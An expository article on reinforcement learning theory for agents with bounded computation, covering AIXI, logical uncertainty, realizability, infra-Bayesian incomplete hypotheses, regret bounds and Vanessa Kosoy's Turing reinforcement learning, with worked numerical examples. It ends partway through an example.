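# Reinforcement learning agents with bounded computation that reason about other agents

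## What reinforcement learning theory assumes about computation and other agents

Reinforcement learning is the study of agents that learn how to act from reward. In 2019, Vanessa Kosoy proposed Turing reinforcement learning (TRL), which adds a computer to such an agent. The agent chooses programs, the computer runs them for a limited time, and the agent learns from the outputs much as it learns from its other observations. The proposal belongs to agent foundations, a field that tries to define mathematically what an agent is and what it can achieve.

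Suppose a program has ten seconds to decide whether to cooperate with a second program. It has the second program's source code and a computer on which it can run anything until the time is up. It could run the second program to see what it outputs, but if the second program works by running the first, the ten seconds may pass without an answer. It could instead run a simplified version, test the second program on easier cases, or guess. Each option takes time, and anything the program learns is about code it had from the start.

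Standard theory leaves most of this out. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) points out that the field has an agreed mathematical model of an environment (the Markov decision process, in which the current state contains everything relevant to what happens next) but no agreed model of an agent. The paper lists limited resources and the agent's place inside its environment among the questions that the field's basic mathematical language mostly cannot express.

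### Agents, environments and regret

Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, defines an agent as a system that interacts with an environment in cycles. In each cycle, the agent takes an action and the environment returns an observation and a numerical reward. The history is the record of all actions, observations and rewards so far. A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action, or the probabilities of its possible actions, for every possible history. An environment is a rule that gives the probabilities of the next observation and reward for every history and action.

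A policy in this sense is a lookup table, usually an infinite one. The definition doesn't include the time it takes to find the right entry.

If the interaction never ends, the rewards may add up to infinity, so the theory uses a discount, a number γ between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, take rewards between 0 and 1 and define the value of a policy as the expectation of

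(1 − γ) × (r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …).

The factor in front keeps the value between 0 and 1 as well. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35 per cent as much as the same reward now.

The agent does not know which environment it is in. A Bayesian agent starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible environment. After every cycle, it multiplies each environment's probability by the probability of that environment producing what just happened, then rescales the results to sum to 1. It then follows the policy with the highest expected value under these beliefs.

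*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) defines a natural benchmark for such a learner, an agent called AIμ that knows the true environment from the beginning. A learner's regret is how much less reward it gets than a benchmark of this kind.

Suppose an agent chooses between two levers for ten rounds. One lever gives a reward of 1 every time and the other gives nothing, and the agent's prior assigns probability 1/2 to each lever being the good one. The agent pulls the left lever first. If left is good, it stays with that lever and gets 10, so its regret is 0. If right is good, it gets nothing in the first round, switches, and finishes with 9. An agent that knew the good lever from the start would get 10, so the regret is 1. The average regret over the prior is 0.5, and no policy can do better because the agent can't tell which lever is good before its first pull. If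 the game continues forever, the loss in the bad case, in units of value, is 0.1 at γ = 0.9 and 0.01 at γ = 0.99. Learning theorists look for this pattern, in which the loss from learning shrinks towards zero as the agent gives more weight to the long run.

Under a different rule, the left lever pays if a certain digit of a long calculation is even, and the right lever pays if it is odd. Every round uses a new digit, which takes an hour to compute, and the agent has one second to choose. Even if the agent knows this rule perfectly, it has to guess. Compared with a benchmark that always pulls the lever that pays, it loses 5 of the 10 rewards on average, while an agent with unlimited computation would lose none. More rounds will not help the limited agent unless it discovers a shortcut in the calculation.

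### AIXI

Hutter's AIXI is the clearest example of an agent with unlimited computation. Its prior, devised by the mathematician Ray Solomonoff, covers every computable environment and gives more weight to simple ones. Roughly speaking, each additional bit in the shortest program for an environment halves that environment's weight. AIXI updates this prior on its history and takes the action with the highest expected future reward.

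Hutter openly assumes unlimited computational resources, with good reason. He observes that unlimited computing power would make perfect chess trivial but not driving a car, because nobody has written down exactly what the problem of driving is. AIXI is meant to define the general problem, leaving how to approximate the solution as a separate question.

According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), AIXI is optimal in the sense that no other agent has a higher expected reward averaged over all computable environments with Solomonoff's weights. It does not earn the most reward in each individual environment. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of what such theories leave out, calls this optimality "fairly trivial", since it more or less restates how Hutter defined the agent.

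No algorithm computes AIXI. In an interview with Will Petillo, Kosoy attributes this to the individual hypotheses, which include every program, even those that take arbitrarily long or never stop. No general method can tell which ones will stop. The number of hypotheses alone would not necessarily be a problem, because clever algorithms can sometimes search an exponentially large space.

Hutter's remedy is a bounded version, AIXI*tl*, which he proves to be at least as good, in a sense he defines, as any agent whose program has length at most *l* and which computes for at most time *t* per cycle. AIXI*tl* needs time of the order of *t* × 2^*l* per cycle, which is about 4 × 10²² years when *l* is only 100 bits and *t* is one second. The guarantee therefore compares AIXI*tl* with agents that need far less computation, and it does not help an agent that has to meet the same deadline as its rivals.

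*From Grind to Grasp* (2026) lists the work that the ideal does not count: reading observations, selecting computations, using or keeping their results, and updating beliefs. Since this work uses none of AIXI's resources, AIXI gains nothing by storing an answer to reuse. The program with ten seconds mainly has to decide what to read, compute, keep and update.

### Logical uncertainty

The trillionth decimal digit of pi follows from the definition of pi, and people have computed it, but an agent with ten seconds and an ordinary computer cannot compute it in time. If the agent has to bet on the digit, assigning a probability of 1/10 to each possibility seems sensible. Uncertainty about facts that follow from what an agent knows, but that it has not computed, is called logical uncertainty.

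Ordinary probability theory does not allow an agent to be uncertain about a digit of pi. As Demski and Garrabrant explain, a probability distribution gives probability 1 to every logical truth, so an ideal Bayesian agent is certain of the correct digit before it has calculated anything. The agent also cannot treat the digit like any other unknown feature of the environment. Its prior for an unknown lever lists two environments, either of which could be real, but its prior for the digit would have to list ten, nine of which contradict the definition of pi.

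A second misfit is that an agent in the model above changes its beliefs only when an observation arrives, whereas a person can change their beliefs by working out a digit, without any new input from outside. TRL gets around this by running the calculation on the attached computer, so that the result arrives as an observation.

The same point applies to other agents. If the second program is deterministic and the first has the second's source code and inputs, then the second program's choice follows from that information, just as the digit follows from the definition of pi. An ideal Bayesian agent would therefore already know the choice. If it knew its own source code, it would also know its own future action, and it would then be unclear what it means for the agent to weigh that action against the alternatives.

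### Realizability and the agent's place in the world

Most guarantees for Bayesian agents assume realizability, meaning that the agent assigns the true environment a prior probability above zero. *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) notes that agents such as AIXI typically work well only under this condition.

Demski and Garrabrant describe a guarantee for Bayesian prediction that holds even when every hypothesis is wrong. If the hypotheses are treated as experts, the predictor's total prediction loss exceeds that of any one expert by at most the logarithm of one over that expert's prior probability. An expert with a prior of 1/1024 can therefore be ahead by at most ten bits in total, however long the sequence. The guarantee only covers prediction relative to the experts on the list, and the predictor's beliefs may never settle.

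For example, suppose a coin is fair, but the agent considers only two hypotheses, that heads comes up three times in four or that it comes up one time in four. Each head triples the odds in favour of the first hypothesis, and each tail divides them by three. The odds therefore depend on the number of heads minus the number of tails, which for a fair coin swings arbitrarily far in both directions. The agent will forever alternate between being almost certain of the first hypothesis and almost certain of the second. If it chooses its actions by these beliefs, it will keep changing its behaviour for no reason.

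Realizability fails for two reasons when an agent is part of a larger world and shares it with other agents. One is that the world is larger than the agent. AIXI, by contrast, stands outside its environment. In Hutter's formalism, the agent and the environment are two machines that exchange symbols on shared tapes, and each has a private work tape that the other cannot reach. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare AIXI to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but does not believe that the game is simulating them. Nothing that happens in the game can overwrite the player's policy. Another character in the game cannot read the player's source code either, though this may happen to the program in the opening example.

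An embedded agent, by contrast, is part of the environment it acts on. It runs on hardware that obeys the same laws as everything else, and a complete model of its world would have to include a complete model of the agent, including the model itself. Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The World Is Bigger!*, make this precise for agents inside a universal computer. They use the example of Conway's Game of Life, a grid of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends on its eight neighbours. The grid can simulate any algorithm, so a finite patch of it can in principle contain an agent. They prove that such an agent only partially observes its environment, which has infinitely many states, and that the agent always has less capacity than the environment, however large the agent is.

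A world can be "bigger" than an agent even if the agent can represent its laws. The rules of the Game of Life fit into a sentence, so quite a small agent could write down the true laws of its world and give them a high prior. But it could not run them forward for the whole grid in time to act on the result. Having a hypothesis on the list matters less here than being able to compute its predictions in time. Part of Kosoy's answer is to allow hypotheses that describe some regularities of the environment and leave the rest open.

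One way to try to include AIXI in its own model is to have it predict its own actions along with its observations, using a single universal distribution. Wyeth and Hutter studied this variant. AIXI is harder to compute than any environment in its hypothesis class, so its own behaviour falls outside that class and realizability fails. They proved that, for some sequences of actions, the predictor never properly learns even an environment whose reward is just the last action. An adversary picks the actions in that proof, and it is unknown whether the agent's own policy would ever produce them. The result therefore shows that a learning guarantee is missing, but doesn't prove that the variant would behave badly in practice. They also showed that a standard rescaling of the predictor lets it learn every deterministic environment.

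The other reason is that the environment may contain an agent as complex as the learner. The relevant condition, which game theorists call a grain of truth, is that each player's prior gives positive probability to the strategies the other players actually follow. Meulemans and colleagues explain why this condition is hard to meet. Suppose two Bayesian agents each have a list of policies the other might follow, and each works out its best policy given its list. The first agent's best policy may not be on the second agent's list. Adding it changes the second agent's beliefs, which may change that agent's best policy to one missing from the first agent's list. Adding that policy may in turn change the first agent's best policy again. Avoiding this cycle requires lists that already contain the best policies of the agents who use them. Meulemans and colleagues credit papers from 2016 and 2025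 with finding such lists for idealised agents with unlimited computation.

If program A decides by running program B to the end, A takes longer than B. If B also decides by running A to the end, B takes longer than A. These cannot both be true, so neither program finishes.

Demski and Garrabrant note that in ordinary machine learning, realizability may well be false but can usually be assumed without contradiction. Among agents that reason about each other, the assumption can be inconsistent. For example, two players of rock-paper-scissors who both want to win cannot both predict the other's next move better than chance and act on the prediction.

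### Two games

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. The first number in each cell is the row player's payoff.

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the other player's choice is fixed, a player gets more by defecting: 5 rather than 3 if the other cooperates, and 1 rather than 0 if the other defects. But if both defect, each gets 1, and if both cooperate, each gets 3. In the twin version of the game, both players are copies of the same program in the same situation. In the version from the opening picture, the programs may differ, but each can read the other.

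Newcomb's problem has one player, two boxes and a predictor, often called Omega. The first box holds $1,000, and the second holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The player may take the second box alone or take both. Before the player chooses, Omega predicts the choice and puts the $1,000,000 in the second box only if it expects the player to take that box alone. Omega is very reliable. If the prediction is correct, a player who takes one box gets $1,000,000 and a player who takes both gets $1,000. If it is wrong, a player who takes one box gets nothing and a player who takes both gets $1,001,000.

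Philosophers disagree about what the player should do, and the answer depends on what it means for a choice to affect a prediction that someone has already made. For a learning theorist, the problem starts earlier, with the player's hypotheses. In the interview with Petillo, Kosoy treats the problem as a special case of failed realizability, because Omega works by simulating the player, and a player who tried to simulate Omega in return would run into the same circularity as the two programs that run each other.

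## Hypotheses that describe only part of the environment

An agent that cannot model Omega, or a second program as complex as itself, may still know something useful about them. It may know, for example, that the second program always answers within ten seconds or never defects first. Infra-Bayesianism, which Kosoy developed with Alexander Appel, is a theory of how an agent can learn such regularities and act on them without modeling everything else. It applies the representation of beliefs used in imprecise probability, an older branch of decision theory, to reinforcement learning.

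An incomplete hypothesis specifies some regularities of the environment and leaves the rest open. Mathematically, it is the set of all environments that have those regularities. The set is convex, which means that if it contains two environments, it also contains every random mixture of them. It must also be closed, a technical condition that ensures a worst member exists. An ordinary hypothesis is a set with a single member.

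The value of a policy π under a hypothesis H is the lowest expected reward that π gets in any member of the set:

V(π, H) = min { V(π, e) : e in H }.

The agent picks the policy whose lowest expected reward across the environments consistent with H is highest. That reward is the maximin value of H. Allowing mixtures of these environments doesn't change the value, because a policy's expected reward in a mixture of two environments lies between its expected rewards in the two.

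Researchers often picture the minimum as the choice of an imaginary opponent called Murphy, who sees the agent's policy and then picks the worst environment in the set. Mathematically, this is a two-player zero-sum game, though the agent need not face a real opponent. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) explains that Murphy represents caution about uncertainty that the agent cannot express as a probability.

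Kosoy illustrates this with the Ellsberg paradox. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. People usually value a bet on the second urn less, whichever colour they bet on. No single probability of red explains this, because for each urn the values of a $100 bet on red and a $100 bet on black would have to add up to $100. The preference does make sense if people use a set of probabilities and value each bet by its worst case. If the chance of red in the second urn can be anything from 40 to 60 per cent, each bet has a worst-case value of $40. The two bets together are still worth $100, more than the sum of their separate worst-case values, because one of them is sure to pay.

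### A sequence that is half predictable

Suppose an environment produces one bit per round for 100 rounds. The even-numbered bits are always 0, and the agent knows nothing about the odd-numbered bits. Before each bit, the agent can bet one unit at even odds on 0 or 1, or make no bet.

The hypothesis "even bits are 0" is the set of all probability distributions over sequences in which every even bit is 0 with probability 1. The odd bits can follow any distribution. For example, they can be fair coin flips, all 1s, or generated by a rule that no algorithm can compute. The agent earns 50 units by betting on 0 in every even round. In the odd rounds, Murphy can make any predictable bet lose, so the agent does best to sit out, and the maximin value is 50.

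In an interview on the podcast AXRP, Kosoy uses a sequence like this to explain why a Bayesian agent has trouble doing the same. A Bayesian agent needs complete hypotheses, which give a probability for every bit. If its hypotheses are all deterministic programs and none of them produces the real odd bits, the agent will eventually rule out every program, including those that had the even bits right, and so lose the pattern. To keep the pattern, it could add a hypothesis in which the even bits are 0 and the odd bits are fair coin flips, but nothing it knows supports that distribution for the odd bits.

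Averaging over the whole set does not avoid this, because the average is itself a single distribution with definite predictions for the odd bits. The agent is also limited to distributions simple enough for it to compute. Kosoy describes Bayesian agents as having a dogmatic belief that the world has low computational complexity.

An agent that invents a distribution for the odd bits can lose everything it wins on the even bits. Suppose the odd bits come from a process that can compute the agent's beliefs and always outputs the bit the agent considers less likely. An agent that maximises expected reward bets whenever it considers one bit even slightly more likely, so it loses every odd round in which it does. In the worst case, it wins 50 units, loses 50 and finishes with nothing. The guarantee for Bayesian prediction relative to experts doesn't prevent this. If the fair-coin hypothesis is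 on the list, the guarantee keeps the agent's probabilities for the odd bits close to 1/2 most of the time, but a probability of 0.501 still leads to a full bet.

### Combining and updating hypotheses

An infra-Bayesian agent can have a prior over incomplete hypotheses, just as a Bayesian agent has a prior over environments. The value of a policy is then the average of its worst-case values under the hypotheses, weighted by the prior.

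Hypotheses can also be combined like logical statements. The conjunction of two hypotheses is the set of environments that satisfy both. For example, let A be the hypothesis that the even bits are 0, and let B be the hypothesis that bits 1, 5, 9 and so on up to 97 are 1. Over 100 rounds, A has a maximin value of 50 and B has a maximin value of 25. Their conjunction fixes 75 bits, so its maximin value is 75. A conjunction never lowers the maximin value, because it gives Murphy no new environments to choose from.

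If two hypotheses contradict each other, their intersection is empty. For example, A and the hypothesis that every third bit is 1 give different values for bit 6. The minimum over an empty set is infinite by convention, and Kosoy uses this to represent impossible events, such as a perfect predictor making a mistake.

The number of possible conjunctions can double with each new regularity, so 20 compatible regularities have more than a million, and an agent can't simply list them all. Kosoy told AXRP that reasoning in this kind of logic might be easier than in classical logic under some assumptions, but that she and her collaborators had not proved anything about it.

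Updating is harder than in Bayesian theory. The obvious method is to condition every distribution in the set on what the agent has observed, but this can make an agent abandon its best plan. Suppose an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 others, which are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Someone draws a ball. If it is yellow, the agent wins a prize. Otherwise, the agent is told that the ball is not yellow and wins the prize if it correctly guesses whether the ball is red or black. A plan to guess black wins with probability 2/3 whatever the proportions, because it wins on all 60 black and yellow balls. A plan to guess red wins with probability only 1/3 in the worst case, so the agent should plan to guess black. But if it conditions each distribution separately after hearing that the ball is not yellow, it switches to red, because the probability of red is at least 1/3 while the probability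 of black could be as low as 0.

Kosoy and Appel solve this by keeping two extra numbers with each distribution. One is a weight for how probable the observation was under that distribution, and the other is the expected reward in the cases that did not happen. If the urn holds y yellow balls, guessing black is then worth (60 − y)/90 for the case that happened plus y/90 for the case that did not. The total is 2/3 for every y, so the agent keeps to its plan. The drawback is that, unlike Bayes' rule, this update depends on the agent's rewards and on what it would have done in other circumstances.

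### What an agent can learn

The main guarantee concerns classes of hypotheses. A class is learnable if, for each discount γ, there is a policy that works for the whole class in the following sense. For every hypothesis H in the class and every environment e in H, the shortfall

(maximin value of H) − (value of the policy in e)

has an upper limit of at most zero as γ approaches 1, at a rate that doesn't depend on which member of H is real. In other words, if the environment satisfies a hypothesis in a learnable class, the agent's long-run reward approaches at least what that hypothesis guarantees, although the agent didn't know at the start which hypothesis was true. If the environment satisfies several, the agent gets at least the highest of their maximin values. If it satisfies none, there is no guarantee.

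This is a much weaker assumption than realizability, but the agent's guarantee covers only hypotheses in the class. If A and B are both true and in the class but their conjunction is not in the class, the agent is guaranteed 50 units rather than 75.

Traps, meaning mistakes that an agent can never undo, can make a class of environments unlearnable. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), Kosoy's overview of her research programme, describes two environments. In one, action A leads permanently to a good state and action B permanently to a bad one. In the other, the effects are swapped. The overview concludes that no regret bound can cover both. If the good state gives a reward of 1 per step and the bad state gives 0, an agent that picks A with probability p gets an average of p in one environment and 1 − p in the other. In at least one of them, its average is therefore at least 1/2 below the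 best possible, however much weight it gives to the long run. In the earlier example, by contrast, an agent that chose the wrong lever for one round lost only a single reward.

Kosoy considers traps especially serious when there are other agents, because they have memory. If a program defects once to see what happens, its partner may never cooperate with it again.

Even without traps, learning can be very slow. In another of Kosoy's examples, a terminal gives a reward only if the agent enters the right password, and a wrong password sends the agent back to the start. No mistake is permanent, and a short program can describe the whole environment, but guessing a random 20-bit password takes about half a million attempts on average.

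Kosoy has argued informally that something like the absence of traps is enough for learnability. The reason is easy to see in the simple case where time is divided into episodes, nothing carries over between episodes, and the agent has K hypotheses about what can happen within an episode. For each hypothesis, the agent works out the policy with the highest worst-case reward. It then treats these K policies as the arms of a bandit, a problem of repeatedly choosing among options and seeing only the reward of the chosen one.

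The algorithm Exp3 solves this problem even if an adversary sets the rewards. It gives each arm a weight and picks arms at random, favoring those with higher weights. After each episode, it divides the reward by the probability it had given to the chosen arm, so that rarely chosen arms are not at a disadvantage, and uses the result to raise that arm's weight. Over T episodes with K arms, its total reward falls short of the best single arm's by an amount of order √(KT), ignoring logarithmic factors. If one of the hypotheses is true, the policy for that hypothesis earns at least the hypothesis's maximin value on average in every episode, whatever happened before. Exp3 therefore earns at least that much per episode in the long run. The shortfall per episode is of order √(KT)/T, which for ten hypotheses and rewards between 0 and 1 is about 0.03 after 10,000 episodes and 0.003 after a million.

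### Regret bounds and their computational cost

Exp3 is useless when the number of hypotheses is very large or infinite, so researchers have looked for bounds that depend on the structure of the hypotheses. Kosoy's thesis on imprecise bandits studies hypotheses that consist of linear equations. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) develops a more general theory, and *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) gives a case that a learner can solve efficiently. All three measure regret against the maximin value of the true hypothesis. In the table, T is the number of rounds or episodes, and Õ means "at most of this order, ignoring logarithmic factors".

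| Work | Setting | Regret | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kosoy | Linear equations on the average outcome | Õ(√T), or order log T with a positive gap (up to logarithms of other parameters) | Not analysed |
| Appel and Kosoy | Episodes of length H with S states and A actions | Õ(H√(S³AT)) | Not efficient |
| Kosoy and Pathak | Linear equations, with balls as the sets of actions and outcomes | Õ(√T) | Polynomial time |

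One of Kosoy's examples is an algorithm that sets a city's traffic lights every day. Residents make a fixed number of leisure trips on average, but whether they go to the beach or the cinema depends on the weather, the films and perhaps the lights. The hypothesis fixes the average total and lets Murphy choose the split. An ordinary stochastic bandit can't represent this, because the split follows no fixed distribution. Standard adversarial bandits don't fit either, because a small change in the lights may change drivers' behaviour abruptly.

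Kosoy's algorithm, IUCB, keeps a set of plausible hypotheses and selects the one with the highest maximin value. It plays that hypothesis's best action until the average outcome rules out a substantial part of the set, then selects again. The agent does well if the hypothesis is right and learns something if it is wrong. The logarithmic bound applies when there is a gap, which roughly means that any hypothesis that would lead the agent to a bad action predicts outcomes for that action that are visibly different from the actual ones.

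The bound holds only if the hypotheses constrain just the expected outcome, do so through equations, and can all be described by a finite number of parameters. The reward must also be a convex function of the outcome that does not change too quickly. Inequalities are much harder to handle than equations. Kosoy proved a lower bound on regret for a family of hypotheses that approaches inequalities in the limit. In 21 dimensions, regret in that limit grows at least as fast as T^0.9, which is almost in proportion to the number of rounds, T. A natural hypothesis such as "this action's average reward is at least 0.6" is an inequality, so the good rates do not automatically extend to it.

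Appel and Kosoy allow an action to be a whole policy for an episode, so their framework also covers reinforcement learning. In each round, their algorithm estimates the possible outcomes of every action, using a procedure that imitates a prediction market. It then chooses randomly among actions, balancing likely regret against information that would distinguish the hypotheses. Their upper and lower bounds do not match exactly, but together they determine which classes allow regret to grow as T raised to a power below 1. The √T rate in the table improves on an earlier bound that grew as T^(2/3). At a million episodes, this reduces the bound from 10,000 to 1,000, before other factors. When they wrote, it was not known whether a polynomial-time algorithm could also achieve a rate of order √T in this setting.

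Learning theorists often compare an agent with the best fixed policy in hindsight. Appel and Kosoy use a weaker benchmark, the maximin value, because the stronger comparison can be hopeless. They cite a family of environments in which regret against the best policy in hindsight is exponential in the length of an episode. *On the Complexity of Adversarial Decision Making* (2022) similarly finds that, for Markov decision processes, a measure of learning difficulty becomes exponentially larger when an adversary controls the outcomes.

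Kosoy and Pathak count a learner as computationally efficient if it runs in time polynomial in T and in the size of the problem's description, and if its regret grows no faster than T raised to a fixed exponent below 1, times a polynomial in that size. Without the condition on regret, an exponentially slow learner could qualify by delaying its long computation until so many rounds had passed that the running time was small relative to the amount of data.

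In a simpler algorithm from the same paper, the agent keeps an ellipsoid (a stretched ball) that represents the combinations of actions and average outcomes it believes possible, rather than trying to learn the true equations completely. It plays one action for a block of about T^(2/3) rounds and averages the results to reduce the noise. If the average falls outside the ellipsoid, the agent enlarges the ellipsoid to include it, which happens only a logarithmic number of times. Directions that Murphy never uses stay unknown, but this adds no regret. This version has regret of order T^(2/3), and the main algorithm improves it to √T, which is optimal up to logarithmic factors.

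The efficient case requires the sets of actions and outcomes to be balls, the reward to be linear, and the equations to stay clear of merely touching the edge of the outcome set. Kosoy and Pathak report that several small generalisations are NP-hard, so no polynomial-time algorithm exists for them unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. An agent with ten seconds can't yet rely on these results for hypotheses about arbitrary programs.

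### Is the worst case too pessimistic?

Suppose another agent chooses the odd bits in the betting game and picks 1 for 60 per cent of them. Betting on 1 would earn an average of 0.2 units per odd round. An agent that leaves the odd bits to Murphy would turn down this bet and earn nothing from them, even if it suspected that the other agent preferred 1. A person with ordinary caution and the same suspicion would probably make a small bet.

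Kosoy replies that choosing a policy by its worst case gives guarantees. If the true environment is in the set, the agent's expected reward is at least the minimum over the set, so a policy with a higher minimum guarantees a higher expected reward. Choosing a policy by its best case gives no such guarantee, because the true environment may be much worse than the best one.

This is correct, but it only shows that the agent should secure the minimum, which it can do while still trying to earn more. Suppose the game lasts 10,000 rounds. The agent bets on 0 in the even rounds and on 1 in the odd rounds, but stops betting in the odd rounds if it ever falls 20 units behind on those bets. If Murphy controls the odd bits, the agent loses at most 20 of the 5,000 units that the even rounds guarantee. If the odd bits are independently 1 with probability 0.6, the chance of ever falling 20 units behind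 is at most (2/3)^20, or about 3 in 10,000. The agent can then expect to earn almost 1,000 units more than it would by not betting in the odd rounds.

Adding a second hypothesis, under which the odd bits are 1 with probability 0.6, gives a learning agent a reason to behave this way. Appel and Kosoy point out that any algorithm with low regret on every hypothesis in a class earns at least roughly the highest maximin value among the true hypotheses, so it also exploits environments that aren't hostile. IUCB is optimistic about which hypothesis is true and pessimistic only about what that hypothesis leaves unspecified.

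With a plain set of distributions and rewards linear in money, an agent that chooses by the worst case does best by betting either as much as it can or nothing. The weighted distributions that Kosoy and Appel introduced for updating can make an intermediate bet optimal. For example, suppose an agent has 50 cents and a belief with two members, certainty of 0 with weight 3 and certainty of 1 with weight 1. If it bets x dollars on 1 at even odds, its worst case is the smaller of 3(0.5 − x) and 0.5 + x, which is highest when it bets 25 cents. A plain set represents the claim that the real distribution is in it, which is either true or false. It is less clear what fact about the world would justify a weight of 3. Kosoy suggests reading a weighted set as a lower bound on reward that varies with the real distribution.

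The objection still applies where learning can't help. An agent that faces a decision only once can't learn from earlier rounds whether the environment is hostile. And if a hypothesis allows Murphy to ruin the agent whatever it does, every policy has the same worst-case value, so the agent has no reason to prefer one to another. The worst case can guide the agent's choice only if its hypotheses exclude such environments.

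## Turing reinforcement learning: an agent connected to a computer

An incomplete hypothesis can leave a program's output unspecified, just as it can leave the odd-numbered bits of a sequence unspecified. TRL depends on incomplete hypotheses that still specify how the output relates to the world, for example that a lock opens exactly when the program outputs 1.

Kosoy proposed the model in 2019, in comments on a post in which Abram Demski asked whether sufficiently advanced agents use logic. Demski had argued that agents can learn from thinking much as they learn from experience. Someone who has just learned the rules of chess can improve by working through positions before playing a game, so their progress should depend more on thinking time than on the number of games. Kosoy replied that anyone making this claim should specify what an agent gains by thinking, preferably as a guarantee such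 as a regret bound.

She called TRL "rather half-baked" and had not worked out the details. She first named it CSRL, then renamed it TRL on 19 September 2019 because the model connects a reinforcement learner to a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. Her comments describe the model in a few sentences, without a formal definition, and her claims about its performance are conjecture.

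*Vanessa Kosoy's Shortform*, a running collection of research notes, returns to TRL when discussing other questions, such as how to tell whether a system is an agent and what mathematical facts an agent can learn. One note gives a formal learning condition for an agent with a similar design, but it doesn't use the name TRL or prove that any algorithm meets the condition.

### The agent and its envelope

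In these notes, Kosoy calls the attached computer the envelope. In each cycle, the agent takes an ordinary action, such as pulling a lever, and can also send the envelope a command consisting of a program, an input and a time limit. If the program finishes within the limit, the envelope returns the output. Otherwise, it returns a timeout message. The agent adds the result to its history, along with the observation and reward from the rest of the environment.

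The time limit prevents a program that never stops from blocking the agent forever. When the agent receives a message that the time has run out, it learns that the program needs more steps than the limit allows, but not whether the program would ever finish.

The definition below is a reconstruction from Kosoy's description, not her own definition. Let y be a table that lists the output and running time of every program on every input. The rules of the programming language determine a single correct table, but the agent doesn't know most of its entries. An environment consists of a table y and a rule that gives the probabilities of the next observation and reward for every history. The rule may refer to y, and the envelope takes all its answers from y. A hypothesis is a set of such environments and their random mixtures. As before, the agent judges a policy by its worst case in the set.

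Turing reinforcement learning lets the agent be uncertain about mathematics. A hypothesis can allow many tables, including some in which the trillionth digit of pi is wrong. The agent does not need a probability for each digit, because the hypothesis can leave an entry open for Murphy to fill in.

Murphy has to use the same table throughout. The envelope must give the same answer each time a program is run, and the world must match that answer. Kosoy's description includes this requirement as a prior under which computations produce consistent answers. Without it, running a program would be pointless, because in the worst case the output would be unrelated to the world.

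The prior could also include some facts about how programs work, for example that a program which runs P and adds 1 outputs one more than P does. Kosoy doubts that the algorithm could be even weakly feasible if the prior included anything as strong as proving theorems from the standard axioms of arithmetic.

In the lever game from the first section, each digit takes an hour to compute. Let P be a program that computes the digit for each round. The agent's hypothesis is that in each round the left lever pays exactly when P outputs an even digit and the right lever pays otherwise, and that P takes at most an hour per digit. The time limit is necessary because otherwise Murphy could choose a table in which P never finishes.

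During the game, the agent has only one second per round, so running P doesn't help. But suppose it has eight free hours before a game of ten rounds and knows which digits the game will use. It can compute eight of them in advance and win those rounds whatever table Murphy chooses, because the envelope's answer and the lever's reward depend on the same entry. In the other two rounds, it can choose a lever by flipping a coin, which wins one of them on average. It expects 9 of the 10 rewards, compared with 5 if it had no computer.

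An ordinary reinforcement learner could also treat a computer as part of its environment, but each of its hypotheses would then have to give a probability for the output of every program it might run. The correct hypothesis would contain the answers to all those computations, which the agent cannot work out. Kosoy describes the computer as an oracle that provides purely logical information, and argues that infra-Bayesianism is needed to formalise it. A person may have no probabilities for the oracle's outputs and still have beliefs about how those outputs relate to the world. For example, someone who knows that a chess move came from an exhaustive search of the game tree knows it is a good move, even if they can't see why.

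### Choosing which programs to run

The main advantage Kosoy claims for TRL is better use of computation. She points out that in classical reinforcement learning, a hypothesis is either in the prior or not, which fixes in advance how the agent allocates its computation.

For example, a Bayesian agent with 1,000 hypotheses, each of which takes 1,000 steps to produce a prediction, needs a million steps per cycle to update its beliefs, even if 990 of the hypotheses make no difference to the decision at hand. Its designer can remove the slow hypotheses to save time, but then the agent can never learn them.

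A TRL agent can hold a hypothesis about a program without running the program. It might believe for months that a lock follows program P, and run P only when it wants to open the lock. If ten of its thousand programs matter in a given cycle, it can run just those ten, which takes 10,000 steps instead of a million.

Kosoy expects that researchers could build on the regret bounds for incomplete hypotheses to show that TRL gives better guarantees than classical reinforcement learning with the same resources. Such an improvement would be welcome because, according to *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, limiting the running time of the programs in Solomonoff's prior usually gives an agent that is computable but still far too slow. Some priors, such as those over Markov decision processes with few states, allow nearly optimal learning in polynomial time, but they assume that there are no traps, usually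 don't favour simple explanations, and can't represent sophisticated models of the real world.

The saving in the example doesn't count the computation needed to choose the ten programs. The agent can't just use the envelope to choose them, because it would first have to choose a program to do that. If the agent examines all 1,000 hypotheses in detail before each choice, it may use more computation than the Bayesian agent. It needs a rule for choosing programs that takes little computation, and it would presumably have to learn that rule from experience. Kosoy's comments don't provide such a rule or show that one exists.

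### A slow program and a fast one

Kosoy gave an example of how a TRL agent could replace experience with thinking. The example is not a theorem, and the figures below are illustrative additions to it.

In each round, the environment shows the agent an input, and the agent predicts a bit, earning 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. It has time for only 1,000 steps of computation before it answers. The correct bit is always the output of a program P1 on that input. P1 is 20 bits long and takes 1,000,000 steps. Another program, P2, computes the same function in 100 steps but is 500 bits long.

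The agent doesn't know any of this at the start. It can consider three hypotheses:

- H1: the bit is the output of P1.
- H2: the bit is the output of P2.
- M: P1 and P2 give the same output on every input, and P2 takes at most 100 steps.

Kosoy writes M simply as "H1 = H2", without the time limit on P2. The worst case requires that limit for the same reason as in the lever game.

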